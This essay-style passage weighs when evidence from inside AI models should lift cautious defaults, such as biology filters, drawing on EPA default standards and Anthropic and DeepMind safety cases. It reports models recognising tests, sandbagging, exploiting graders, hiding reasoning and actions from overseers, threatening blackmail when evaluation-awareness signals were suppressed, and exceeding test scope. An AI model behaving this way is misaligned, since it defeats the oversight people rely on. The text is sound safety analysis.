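Finkel (1994), in *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, wanted EPA to depart from a default only on "persuasive evidence", as shown by a general consensus of knowledgeable scientists. The scientists would have to agree that the default was no longer plausible and that the new theory was the most cautious one that still was, not just that the new theory was likely. Finkel placed this standard between proof beyond a reasonable doubt, which would let a single dissenter block a change, and a preponderance of the evidence, which would let EPA switch back and forth as opinion shifted.

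The virus team would fail Finkel's test because a third of the specialists still find it plausible that the model has the knowledge, so the cautious assumption stays. If only one or two still found it plausible, the team might pass.

Finkel thought regulation could still change under his standard, because he distinguished the level of caution from the amount. An agency that always uses an estimate with a 5 per cent chance of being too low keeps its level of caution constant. As research narrows the uncertainty, that estimate moves closer to the best guess, and the amount of caution shrinks. He also thought a cautious starting point suited how research is done, because scientists had put much more effort into theories that would lower estimates of risk than into theories that would raise them. AI developers probably have the same bias, since they have a commercial reason to pay for experiments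 that might justify removing a filter.

Roger McClellan and Warner North replied to Finkel in the National Academies' *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment*. They accepted cautious defaults but thought his test set "an excessively high hurdle" for replacing one and would discourage the research needed to do so. Where the default and the alternative are both plausible, they wanted the assessor to give both estimates to the official who decides. That official could override the cautious estimate but had to present this as policy, not science.

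Under this approach, the virus team's assessor would report that the model probably lacks the knowledge and that a third of the specialists disagree, and would explain what would follow if they were right. The developer's executives could then lift some of the filters and take responsibility for doing so. They would know more than they would learn from Finkel's test. But McClellan and North were writing about public officials, who have no product to sell. An AI company's executives gain from lifting a restriction, so leaving the choice to them offers less protection.

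Both appendices discuss a situation much like the developer's, in which a risk is either close to zero or at some high level *X*, depending on which of two incompatible theories is true. If *p* is the probability that the risk is close to zero, the average risk is (1 − *p*)*X*. Neither side wanted EPA to report only this average, because it matches neither theory. Finkel would keep *X* until a consensus emerged, while McClellan and North would report both possibilities and their probabilities. Likewise, an average over a model that has the knowledge and one that lacks it would describe neither, and the developer needs to plan for each.

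A third standard came from a later committee, on which Finkel also served. In 2009 the National Research Council's *Science and Decisions* called on EPA to replace a default when the alternative is "clearly superior", meaning clearly more plausible. The virus team might well pass this test, but plausibility doesn't measure the consequences of being wrong. An explanation with a 97 per cent chance of being right is clearly superior to one with a 3 per cent chance, yet a developer may reasonably refuse to run a 3 per cent risk of helping someone start a pandemic.

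When EPA assesses a risk under both assumptions, a regulator can choose a limit somewhere between the two results. A filter allows less compromise because it either blocks a question about viruses or lets it through. The developer can still compare its options under both assumptions and look for a restriction it could lift without much harm even if the model turned out to be dangerous.

### What a clean result is worth

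A calculation with invented numbers can show how much the virus team can conclude from its evidence. Only the test set's design is real, and it comes from *AuditBench*, in which researchers made 56 models by planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways.

If a method misses a share *u* of dangerous models, it has a probability of (1 − *u*)^*n* of catching all of *n* independent ones. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *u* at which that probability falls to 5 per cent:

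upper bound on the miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 56 models the bound is about 5 per cent, so a probe with a perfect record could still miss one dangerous model in twenty. A single miss would raise the bound to about 8 per cent.

The formula treats every model as an independent trial. But a probe that detects a behaviour in one model may well detect the same behaviour in three closely related models. If the 56 models amount to 14 independent behaviours, the bound is 19 per cent. The right figure probably lies between that and the formula's original bound. Survey statisticians often make a rough correction by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*, where *k* is the number of related trials in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With four versions of each behaviour and a correlation of 0.5, the 56 models count as about 22 independent trials, and the bound is 12.5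 per cent. In Finkel's terms, all three bounds have the same level of caution, but the amount of caution grows as the number of independent trials falls.

The probability that a new model is dangerous after a clean probe result depends on the probe's miss rate, its false alarm rate and how likely danger seemed beforehand. Suppose the developer started with a 20 per cent chance that the model had dangerous knowledge, and that the probe has a miss rate of 10 per cent and a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would have the knowledge, and the probe would pass 20 of them, along with 760 of the 800 harmless ones. A model that passes would therefore have a 20 / 780, or 2.6 per cent, chance of having the knowledge.

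To bring this down to 0.1 per cent, the team would need a miss rate of about 0.38 per cent. By the formula above, claiming that rate with 95 per cent confidence would take about 790 independent trials without a miss, or about 1,250 with one miss. If each behaviour had four perfectly correlated versions, 790 independent trials would require 3,160 models, compared with the five that the red team prepared in the sandbagging game.

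The starting probability matters as much as the miss rate, and it is harder to defend because no experiment supplies it. The table gives the probability that the model is dangerous after a clean result, assuming a 5 per cent false alarm rate.

| Starting probability | Miss rate 5.2% | Miss rate 10% | Miss rate 19.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 1.4% | 2.6% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 5.2% | 9.5% | 16.9% |

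A developer eager to release its model could assume a 5 per cent starting probability that the model is dangerous and report a reassuring result, while a sceptic who started from a higher probability would find the same result worrying. The developer should therefore give results for a range of starting probabilities. It could also report the factor by which a clean result reduces the odds of danger, which is the same for any starting probability. If the test misses 10 per cent of dangerous models and passes 95 per cent of harmless ones, a clean result divides the odds of danger by 9.5 (0.95 / 0.10).

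These figures also depend on the trials resembling the model under assessment. If real knowledge is harder to detect than planted knowledge, the true miss rate could exceed every bound in the table, no matter how many model organisms the team builds.

### Relaxing one restriction at a time

Whether 2.6 per cent is low enough depends on what the developer wants to do. Let *B* be the benefit of lifting a restriction, *H* the expected harm from lifting it if the model is dangerous, and *p* the probability that it is. On a simple comparison of costs and benefits, lifting the restriction makes sense when

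*p* × *H* < *B*, or *p* < *B* / *H*.

Suppose the harm from removing the filters for everyone would be 1,000 times the benefit. The probability of danger would have to be below 0.1 per cent to justify removing them. The virus team is far from being that confident.

Suppose the developer removes the filters only for a few hundred virologists whose identities it has checked and whose conversations it logs. The benefit might fall to a tenth of what it was and the expected harm to a five-hundredth, because few of these people would misuse the model and the developer could cut off any who did. The acceptable probability then rises to 5 per cent, so 2.6 per cent is low enough. An assessor who had started from 50 per cent would arrive at 9.5 per cent and keep the filters on even for the virologists.

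The developer can reverse this kind of partial relief, and it learns from the logs. Partial relief also fits the court's reasoning about chloroform, that doubt about how far to relax a default does not justify refusing to relax it at all. The main objection is that small concessions add up. Virologists share passwords, a competitor offers the same service to everyone, and each exception becomes the starting point for the next. A developer can limit this by writing down in advance what evidence would justify taking the next step or reversing the last one.

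Some steps can't be taken partially. If the developer publishes the model's weights, it can't restore the filters later for anyone. Interpretability evidence that would justify an experiment with a few hundred virologists would be far too weak to justify publishing the weights.

#### Nanda and Amodei on reliability

Neel Nanda leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and worked with Smith and Chughtai on their critique of deception tests. Writing in a personal capacity in 2025, he explained why he no longer believed that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, meaning something like a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. He had once accepted the argument that a deceptive model can give its overseers whatever answers they want, but should find it much harder to fake its internal processing. He came to think that people who argued this way were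 strict about the flaws of behavioural tests and lenient about those of interpretability, whose best tools also make errors. Without a breakthrough, he expected neither approach to become that reliable for AI systems far more capable than people. He held this view loosely, since he could not predict what large numbers of AI researchers might discover.

He still wanted developers to use interpretability, as one imperfect method among several. It is useful because it may fail in different cases from the others. Suppose the virus team adds a second method that also has a miss rate of 10 per cent and a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. If the two methods' errors are unrelated, only 1 per cent of dangerous models get past both, and a clean result on both cuts the 20 per cent starting probability to about 0.3 per cent. If the second method misses half of the models that the first one missed, the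 probability falls only to about 1.4 per cent.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more hopeful in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He wanted researchers to develop something like a brain scan for AI models that would be very likely to find many kinds of problems, including a tendency to deceive. He set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems by 2027. Nanda wrote his essay to rebut the stronger claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception, and later added a note that Amodei had not quite said that.

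For a developer deciding about a filter, the two positions are closer than they sound. A scan that caught 90 per cent of dangerous models would detect most problems but still leave the 2.6 per cent in the example. Even if Anthropic met Amodei's goal, the scan alone would better support partly relaxing the filters than removing them.

### How EPA's reading of formaldehyde changed

McClellan and North used formaldehyde as an example of science displacing a default. Under the default, the upper estimate of the extra cancer risk from breathing air with 1 part per million of formaldehyde was 0.016. Researchers then measured how much formaldehyde linked DNA to proteins, which indicated how much of the gas reached tissues where cancer might begin. The estimate fell to 0.0028 with measurements from rats and to 0.00033 with measurements from monkeys, almost fifty times lower than the original. McClellan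 and North noted that the true risk could still be zero in every case.

Thirty years later, people still disagree about how to interpret the evidence. In 2024, EPA's Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), which assesses the hazards of individual chemicals, finalised a figure for the cancer risk per unit of formaldehyde in the air. That December, the agency issued its final evaluation of formaldehyde under the Toxic Substances Control Act (*Risk Evaluation for Formaldehyde*). A year later, under a new administration, it asked for comments on a different approach (*Formaldehyde; Updated Draft Risk Calculation Memorandum*, 2025).

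Mondaq's *EPA Seeks Public Comment on Updated Formaldehyde Risk Assessment Under TSCA* reports that EPA proposed to drop the IRIS figures, citing criticism from two federal advisory committees. ALL4's *U.S. EPA Seeks Public Comment on Updated Draft Formaldehyde Risk Calculation Memorandum* reports that the agency was reconsidering figures that did not account for a threshold mode of action at the "portal of entry", the tissue the gas touches first. EPA now proposes to regulate sensory irritation because it expects that concentrations low enough to prevent irritation will also prevent formaldehyde's other effects.

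State attorneys general, in comments published by the California Attorney General, warned that the proposal would almost double the concentration that EPA considers safe to breathe for a short time. Bloomberg Law's *Formaldehyde Would Be Less Risky for Some Workers Under EPA Plan* (2025) reported that EPA would no longer consider the risk unreasonable for some occupations, although it kept its overall finding that formaldehyde poses an unreasonable risk.

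PRHE, a reproductive health programme at the University of California, San Francisco, objected that a threshold conflicts with the conclusions of both IRIS and the National Academies. It argued that formaldehyde is known to cause mutations, which is the usual reason for assuming that no dose is entirely safe. OEHHA (2026), California's office for assessing environmental health hazards, criticised the lack of a linear cancer estimate and worried about the precedent of departing from EPA's cancer guidelines without independent outside review.

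Both sides could point to outside experts. The advisory committees had criticised the IRIS figures, but that does not mean they endorsed the replacement. EPA stated in its 2005 guidelines that peer review would test any decision to depart from them, and OEHHA was in effect asking for such a review. In early September 2026, EPA's page on the evaluation still listed no step after the draft.

After a developer lifts a filter because of an interpretability result, new managers or advisers may read the same activations differently. If the developer recorded only that the evidence was sufficient, nobody will be able to tell whether the science changed or the company's priorities did. The developer should write down the miss rate it accepted, which experts disagreed and why, and how much risk it chose to tolerate. It should label the last of these as a policy judgement.

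### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The company said a model would need to match the most skilled humans at stealth and have at least a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm. It used five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness to argue that Gemini lacked the abilities it would need.

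*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes a review in which six people each spent about a day a week for three months examining the published argument, with little contact with the company. The safety case relied on behavioural tests, but several of the reviewers' criticisms would apply equally to a case based on model activations.

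The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini does not reliably display these abilities on the tests, but only weak support for the company's claim that it lacks them in actual use. They considered expressing this with likelihood ratios, as in the calculation that gave 2.6 per cent above, but used verbal grades because the inputs would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The stealth tests, for example, were less independent than their number suggested. The reviewers' caution is a good reason to treat the virus team's percentages as a way to compare assumptions, not as measurements.

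They also found no proof that Gemini had not sandbagged. More generally, the company was basing a claim about the model's internal abilities on its observed behaviour. Interpretability could help test that claim, for instance through a steering experiment that tries to raise the model's scores.

Evidence from activations could not have helped with other gaps, because it cannot rebut a presumption that nobody has stated precisely. Google DeepMind did not define severe harm, so the reviewers had to supply their own definition, which included any single incident causing losses above $1 billion. The safety case covered "internal deployment", but the reviewers could not tell whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

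Barrett and colleagues challenged the premise about stealth by citing two accidents that required none. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million within 45 minutes. The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' own threshold, and neither accident involved anyone trying to evade detection. Still, if a harmful change can pass ordinary checks by accident, a model might not need exceptional stealth to get one through deliberately.

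The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's bias towards finding it safe. They held the case to the standard of a release decision, though they could not establish whether Google DeepMind had used it to make one. They also praised the company for publishing an argument clear enough to criticise.

### Conditions for keeping the relief

A single round of outside review took four person-months, which is a long time for a company about to release a model. But a developer that has already adopted precautions can keep them in place during the review. A slow review then costs money and annoys legitimate users without increasing the danger.

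Outsiders also need more than a published argument, which lets them find a missing definition but not repeat an ablation. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for papers at a major AI conference, and the same rules would suit a rebuttal. Researchers would publish whatever is safe to publish and show the rest to reviewers in confidence. If they could not show some of the evidence even in confidence, they could still describe the result but not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release.

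The virus team could publish its probe-fitting method, its cut-off and its false alarms on harmless models. It could also let approved reviewers run the probe on the real weights and on the model organisms that contain dangerous knowledge. Under these rules, a developer that refused even this access could use the probe as an extra alarm but not as a reason to lift the filters.

#### Not training on the signal

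The virus probe, like the deception features in Anthropic's sketch, has to stay out of training because models can learn to defeat an internal monitor. If a model had learned to defeat the probe, a flat reading would prove little.

A developer can spoil the evidence even without training on the signal. Suppose it trains ten versions of a model, all dangerous, and releases any version that passes a probe with a miss rate of 10 per cent. If the probe's errors are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent, even though the probe's miss rate has not changed. An assessor therefore needs to know how many versions the developer tested and what it did after each alarm. The developer should also keep a second method in reserve that it does not use in training or in choosing between versions.

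#### Expiry

Google DeepMind did not say how long its case would remain valid. The reviewers considered this a serious gap because developers deliberately improve some of the abilities that the company claimed were missing, such as situational awareness, which makes a model more useful. The reviewers wanted the company to state what observed behaviour would invalidate the case.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI researchers have tended to treat a safety case as a justification for release, written once the model is finished. Engineers in industries such as aerospace and nuclear power instead maintain a safety case from early design until they retire the system.

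The relaxation for the virus team should end as soon as the developer trains the model further, because the probe's record was established on the old weights. It should also end if the model gains tools or longer sessions that the tests did not cover, or if another laboratory finds dangerous knowledge that the same method missed. A fixed end date, perhaps six months away, would cover changes that nobody noticed. The filters should return on that date unless the team has renewed its evidence. Letting the relaxation continue until somebody objects would shift the burden of proof to the people worried about the model.

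Restoring a restriction does not undo what happened while it was relaxed. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) adapt the Google DeepMind case to an imaginary robotics company whose products contain code written by an AI agent. Two of the problems they raise are that the model could become more capable while the safety claim is still in force, and that faulty code could already be in customers' robots when the company detects the fault. The company could withdraw the agent quickly, but it would still have to find and repair the robots.

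## What internal evidence has done in release decisions so far

The virus team is a made-up example, but developers have begun to publish real evidence from inside their models. Much of it appears in system cards, the reports developers issue with a new model to describe its abilities and safety tests. Anthropic has included such evidence in its cards since at least Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, so they show how one company used it over more than a year of releases.

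Internal evidence has mostly given Anthropic reasons to trust its behavioural tests less. It has also supported some reassuring conclusions, but it did not by itself displace a cautious assumption in any of the decisions described here.

### Suppressing the signs of a test

A model that recognises a staged test may behave well for that reason alone. Anthropic's researchers saw signs of this problem in Sonnet 4.5. When they compared its internal features at different stages of training, they found "a dramatic increase in evaluation awareness" on tests of whether the model behaves as intended, according to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6.

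Anthropic has since run several versions of an experiment in which researchers suppress a model's internal signs of evaluation awareness and measure whether it behaves worse. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 includes an early version, and the Opus 4.6 card explains the method in detail.

The researchers write pairs of prompts that differ in whether the model is being tested. In one pair, the first prompt describes an AI undergoing testing through a simulated conversation, and the second describes an AI having a conversation with a user. They record the model's activations on both prompts and subtract one set from the other. If *v*ₗ is the difference at layer *l*, they then replace the activation *h*ₗ with

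*h*ₗ − α*s**v*ₗ

while the model works through a safety test. The factor *s* is the same for every layer, and the researchers choose it so that a strength α of 1 matches the average size of an activation in the middle layer. For Opus 4.6 they used a strength of 0.1, roughly the most they could apply before the model's output began to break down.

They tried four vectors of this kind. Two came from a varied set of prompts about evaluation, one from the pair about testing and conversation, and one from a pair that contrasted fiction with reality. As controls, they used pairs with no relevant meaning, such as a train arriving at a station and one leaving it.

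#### What happened to Opus 4.6

The vector for testing versus conversation had a substantially larger effect than the other vectors and the controls. In automated audits, where an AI investigator stages many scenarios, the model steered with this vector mentioned testing less often and misbehaved more. It became noticeably more willing to help users with harmful requests and to follow harmful standing instructions. Self-preservation and unprompted deception rose less. Anthropic called the overall increase moderate. The steered model misbehaved more than Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did without steering, but less than Sonnet 4.5.

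The rate of more serious misconduct stayed near zero under every vector, even when the model mentioned testing much less often. The model had staged opportunities to sabotage research, frame someone for a crime or commit blackmail.

Anthropic offered two interpretations of the increase in the audits. Opus 4.6 may be more likely to help with misuse in real life than its test results suggest. Alternatively, wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would also wonder this about suspicious requests from real users. The experiment cannot distinguish between them. Subtracting the vector also pushes the model towards treating the exchange as an ordinary conversation, which might make it more trusting of the user as well as less aware of the test.

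Steering also did not fully suppress the model's awareness of being tested. To look for awareness that the model did not state, the researchers used an activation oracle, a language model that describes another model's activations in plain text. They sampled 50 tokens from each response in the blackmail test and counted the response as aware if the oracle's description of the activations at any of those tokens suggested awareness of a test. With steering, the share of aware responses fell substantially but remained fairly high.

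This counting rule probably overstates awareness. If the oracle wrongly reported awareness for 1 per cent of tokens, and its errors were independent, it would flag about 39 per cent of unaware responses (1 − 0.99^50). But if the readings are even roughly right, the model with the near-zero rate of blackmail still often recognised the test.

#### A stronger result on an older model

A later experiment on Sonnet 4.5 shows why incomplete suppression matters. Anthropic published the study in July 2026, using the J-lens, a method for finding internal representations that affect what a model might say later, even if it never says it. In the main test, as described in The Insider's Russian news article *ИИ-модель Claude вела себя этично на проверках безопасности, потому что распознавала слежку*, the model works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having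 an affair.

Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail, but the concepts "fake" and "fictional" were active before it began to answer. When the researchers suppressed those concepts, in some runs the model threatened to reveal the affair.

Opus 4.6 may have passed its blackmail test because its good behaviour depends less on recognising a test than Sonnet 4.5's does, or because the procedure suppressed that recognition too weakly to reveal the dependence. Applying the same procedure to Sonnet 4.5 at the same strength could help distinguish the two explanations. If Sonnet 4.5 still refused to blackmail anyone, the Opus 4.6 result would provide little evidence for the first.

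### Concerns in later cards

In April 2026, the researchers also measured how often Claude Mythos Preview showed internal signs of evaluation awareness without any steering. They found these signs in about 29 per cent of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of the card. *Section 4a*, from the same set of summaries, reports that interpretability methods regularly revealed internal representations of rule violation. The model also occasionally reasoned internally about how a grader would score its work, including attempts at obfuscation, but none of this appeared in its written reasoning.

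If a representation of rule violation is active while a model does something forbidden, it is harder to argue that the model misunderstood its instructions. But the representation may be active only because the prompt mentions a rule, and its presence doesn't show that it influenced the action.

Anthropic also used internal signals to search for problems while training Mythos Preview. *Section 4b*, another of the summaries, describes an automated system that sampled training transcripts and looked for features linked to deception, distress, evaluation awareness and reward hacking (gaming a score instead of doing the task). Researchers then read groups of the transcripts with the strongest activations. This is a sensible way to find bad cases, but it doesn't measure how many the features missed, because nobody reads the transcripts where the features didn't activate strongly.

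The suppression experiment gave more cause for concern in the next two models. allthings.how's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* reports that suppression increased deceptive behaviour more in Opus 4.7 than in earlier models. In Opus 4.8, suppression moderately increased cooperation with misuse, unprompted deception and the omission of important information. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 takes this to mean that evaluation awareness may make the model modestly more honest and thorough. This mild wording implies that the model would be somewhat less honest when it saw no sign of a test.

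Anthropic also compared Opus 4.8's written reasoning with its activations. In about 0.1 per cent of training episodes, the model speculated in its written reasoning about satisfying a grader in ways that departed from the task. Using a tool that reads activations, the researchers found signs that the model was adapting its behaviour to exploit a grader in about 0.5 per cent of the episodes they sampled, and signs of some awareness of a grader in about 5 per cent. The comparison is rough because the 0.5 per cent includes harmless cases and depends on how the researchers prompted the tool. They also sampled only some of the tokens, so the true rates could be higher. Anthropic concluded that reading a model's written reasoning may not be enough to monitor it for grader awareness.

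#### The newest model

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). Both are the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more meant that internal readings linked the awareness to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

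These figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), where cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour. A judge might find that awareness shaped a choice without establishing whether it made the choice better or worse. The suppression experiment is designed to estimate this, so an assessor would want its results alongside the 43 per cent.

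Outsiders can get part of the answer without access to activations. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat, in a quick test that peralice describes as very tentative. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same statement reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. Although this was only one task and the statement may also have hinted at what the tester wanted, a fall of 27 points is large enough to take seriously.

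thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on that model's card, had agreed with Anthropic that awareness was not yet distorting the results much. The blogger predicted that later Opus models would recognise tests more often and mention it less. Mythos 5.2, admittedly from a different line, fits only the first half of the prediction. It voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, as Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports.

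### The dispute over the Opus 4.8 card

An outside critic questions the construct validity of the Opus 4.8 card, meaning whether its tests measure what Anthropic takes them to measure. The critic argues that some of the conclusions are stated more confidently than the methods justify, but doesn't claim that the model is unsafe.

The strongest objection is to the suppression experiment, in which one of the meaningless control directions reduced the model's remarks about testing roughly as much as the real ones did. A drop in such remarks therefore does not show that the researchers suppressed awareness in particular. The critic argues that the result is bad for Anthropic because either the experiment worked and some of the model's openness depends on its being watched, or it failed and the company cannot use it to show how the model behaves when unaware of a test.

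The failed control has different implications for the two measurements, remarks about testing and misbehaviour. A control that reduces remarks about testing shows that counting them is a poor check on the steering, but it would undermine the finding about misbehaviour only if it also increased misbehaviour. An assessor should compare the control's effect on each outcome before discarding the experiment.

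The critic also doubts that Anthropic can rely on the model's written reasoning. Anthropic had found that Opus 4.8 was poor at following instructions about what to include in or leave out of that reasoning, and took this as a sign that the model could not easily hide its intentions there. The critic replies that this is evidence only against deliberate hiding. Some processing may never appear in the text, and the gap between the written and internal signs of grader awareness suggests that this already happens.

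Another complaint is that Anthropic's models judged one another. Opus 4.7 summarised its successor's training transcripts and scored how well the new model followed Anthropic's statement of intended values. A version of Opus 4.7 was also one of the two investigators in the audits. Anthropic acknowledged that the judge's biases might carry over, and it tested whether the judge favoured work labelled as Claude's. The critic points out that a judge can pass that test and still share the other model's blind spots. Separate behavioural tests by AISI and Andon Labs partly answer the complaint, but they covered fewer scenarios.

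The last objection concerns the claim Anthropic set out to rebut. The company prepared no new risk report because Opus 4.8 was not more capable overall than Mythos Preview, although Opus 4.8 scored higher on two tests related to chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had also reworded its higher weapons threshold. The old version covered models that could help attackers create or obtain such weapons and deploy them, while the new one covers models that can substitute for scarce, world-class experts. Anthropic called this a clarification, but the critic reads it as a higher bar. A model that falls short of the new threshold might still have met the old one.

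### What the final ratings rest on

Anthropic uses words rather than numbers to rate the risk that a misaligned model will cause catastrophic harm. Internal findings had little effect on its ratings over 2026.

| Model | Date of card | Alignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| Opus 4.8 | May | Unchanged |
| Mythos 5 | June | Very low |
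| Mythos 5.1 | September | Low |
| Opus 5.5 | September | Low |
| Mythos 5.2 | November | Low |

The summary of the Mythos 5 card originally gave the risk as "low". Two weeks later, Anthropic (2026) corrected this to "very low" to match the body of the card. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties compared with Fable 5, whose risk the company had rated very low.

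The move from "very low" to "low" came in the August 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 attributes it to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. AISI published one such disclosure, about Mythos 5, on 4 August. AISI had asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

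By Anthropic's account, then, the rating changed because of what models had done, not because of what researchers had found in their activations. Internal evidence may still have had an indirect effect. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic warned in the Risk Report that models might recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, which would make good behaviour in those tests weaker evidence. For that reason, the company planned to maintain several parallel lines of argument.

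Anthropic presented its alignment argument for Mythos 5.2 as a list of changes to an earlier argument. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic treated five of the eight main claims as unchanged and accepted that better capabilities weakened the support for two others, but not enough to alter the conclusion. The blogger broadly agreed with the rating but worried that this format lets a company dismiss one small change after another until the original argument no longer holds.

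The remaining claim concerns the model's ability to act covertly. According to a passage quoted in *Anthropic шокираше*, a Macedonian news article from denar.mk, Mythos 5.2 was better than earlier models at concealing its actions in several tests, especially when its overseers could not see its reasoning. Anthropic still thought the model's absolute performance was low enough to support the claim that someone would detect harmful actions when the stakes were high.

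This argument from inability depends on behavioural tests, much like Google DeepMind's case that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not scheme successfully. Help Net Security lists interpretability research among the evidence Anthropic uses, alongside monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and outside testing. Interpretability therefore contributes to the rating, but outsiders cannot tell from this list how much the rating would change without it.

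#### Biology and the right to fewer filters

Anthropic largely no longer needs a presumption about the virus team's original question, whether a model could help someone with little training make a biological weapon. The company judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 treats Opus 5.5 the same way. It remains open whether models meet the higher threshold of being able to replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

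Anthropic's evidence on that threshold is behavioural. For Mythos 5.2, teams of people worked with the model on difficult scientific problems, and graders scored their reports. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The graders estimated that the work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. Anthropic also cited the model's persistent errors of judgement, such as overrating the novelty of small variations on existing work. thezvi agreed that the model had not crossed the threshold but asked what score would have changed the company's mind. An interpretability team adding to this evidence would face the same question.

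Anthropic relaxed some restrictions in November. In early testing, Fable 5.2's filters blocked about 40 per cent fewer biology requests and 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1's. But the company claimed only that the new safeguards were as robust as the old ones, not that the model was less dangerous. Vetted organisations can also apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards. Both arrangements gave users some of the access they might have gained from a successful rebuttal of the conservative assumptions, without Anthropic having to prove that the model lacked any particular knowledge.

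A dispute about AI research shows the opposite problem, in which a developer judges itself to be below a threshold despite uncertain evidence. One of Anthropic's thresholds applies if its models double the pace of its AI progress. METR, an independent testing organisation, estimated that they had multiplied the pace by 1.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. The estimate was for a newer internal model than Mythos 5.2, but thezvi considered the two models close enough that Anthropic could not confidently rule out a factor of 2 for Mythos 5.2. The day after the release, Anthropic acknowledged in an investor filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Neither side relied on evidence from model activations.

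### Other developers

Published evidence from other companies is a poor basis for comparison. Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro relied on behavioural tests. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi called OpenAI's system card for that model "stingy" after reading Anthropic's cards for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7.

The public record of how internal evidence affects releases comes mostly from Anthropic, which chooses what to include. A finding that raises concern is a little more credible than one that reassures, because publishing it goes against the company's interests. OpenAI may use internal evidence in decisions that it doesn't explain in public, so a short system card doesn't prove that a company ignores such evidence.

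### The closest examples of a rebuttal

Two experiments in the Opus 4.6 card come nearest to contradicting the view that internal evidence only adds to concern.

In one case, researchers explained why Opus 4.6, while solving a geometry problem in training, repeatedly worked out that the answer was 24 but then wrote 48, with mounting signs of distress. The answer key was wrong, so training had rewarded the model for writing 48. The researchers used an attribution graph, which shows how features contribute to an output, to trace the wrong answer to a feature for saying "48" that was already active while the model read the problem. An activation oracle also described 48 as the standard answer.

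This closely resembles a mode of action, because the researchers traced the distress to a wrong answer key, a problem specific to training. Anthropic did not see such distress in ordinary pilot use and did not expect it to be common outside training. But the episode raised questions about the model's welfare and reasoning, not about whether the model was dangerous, and no safeguard depended on the explanation.

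The other experiment tested for sandbagging. It is the strongest published case here of using internal evidence to support less caution. The researchers suppressed the vectors for evaluation awareness, and others linked to refusal, while Opus 4.6 answered questions from LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology knowledge. The scores did not change significantly, so the researchers found no sign of sandbagging.

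Anthropic needed such evidence because its other checks had limits. A model had screened 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests, and researchers who reviewed the suspicious ones found no explicit sandbagging. Anthropic had also compared scores on about 200 tasks over the course of training and found that a later version did worse on eight. It could explain six of these declines. The other two were on tasks about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a brief investigation suggested harmless variation. Anthropic admitted that this kind of assessment could easily miss subtle sandbagging that the tested model never put into words.

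Measured against what a rebuttal needs, the biology experiment has clear gaps.

| Requirement | What the experiment provides | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Causal support | Steering with a control run, but no reported success on a model known to sandbag | Partial |
| Measured misses | No miss rate | None |
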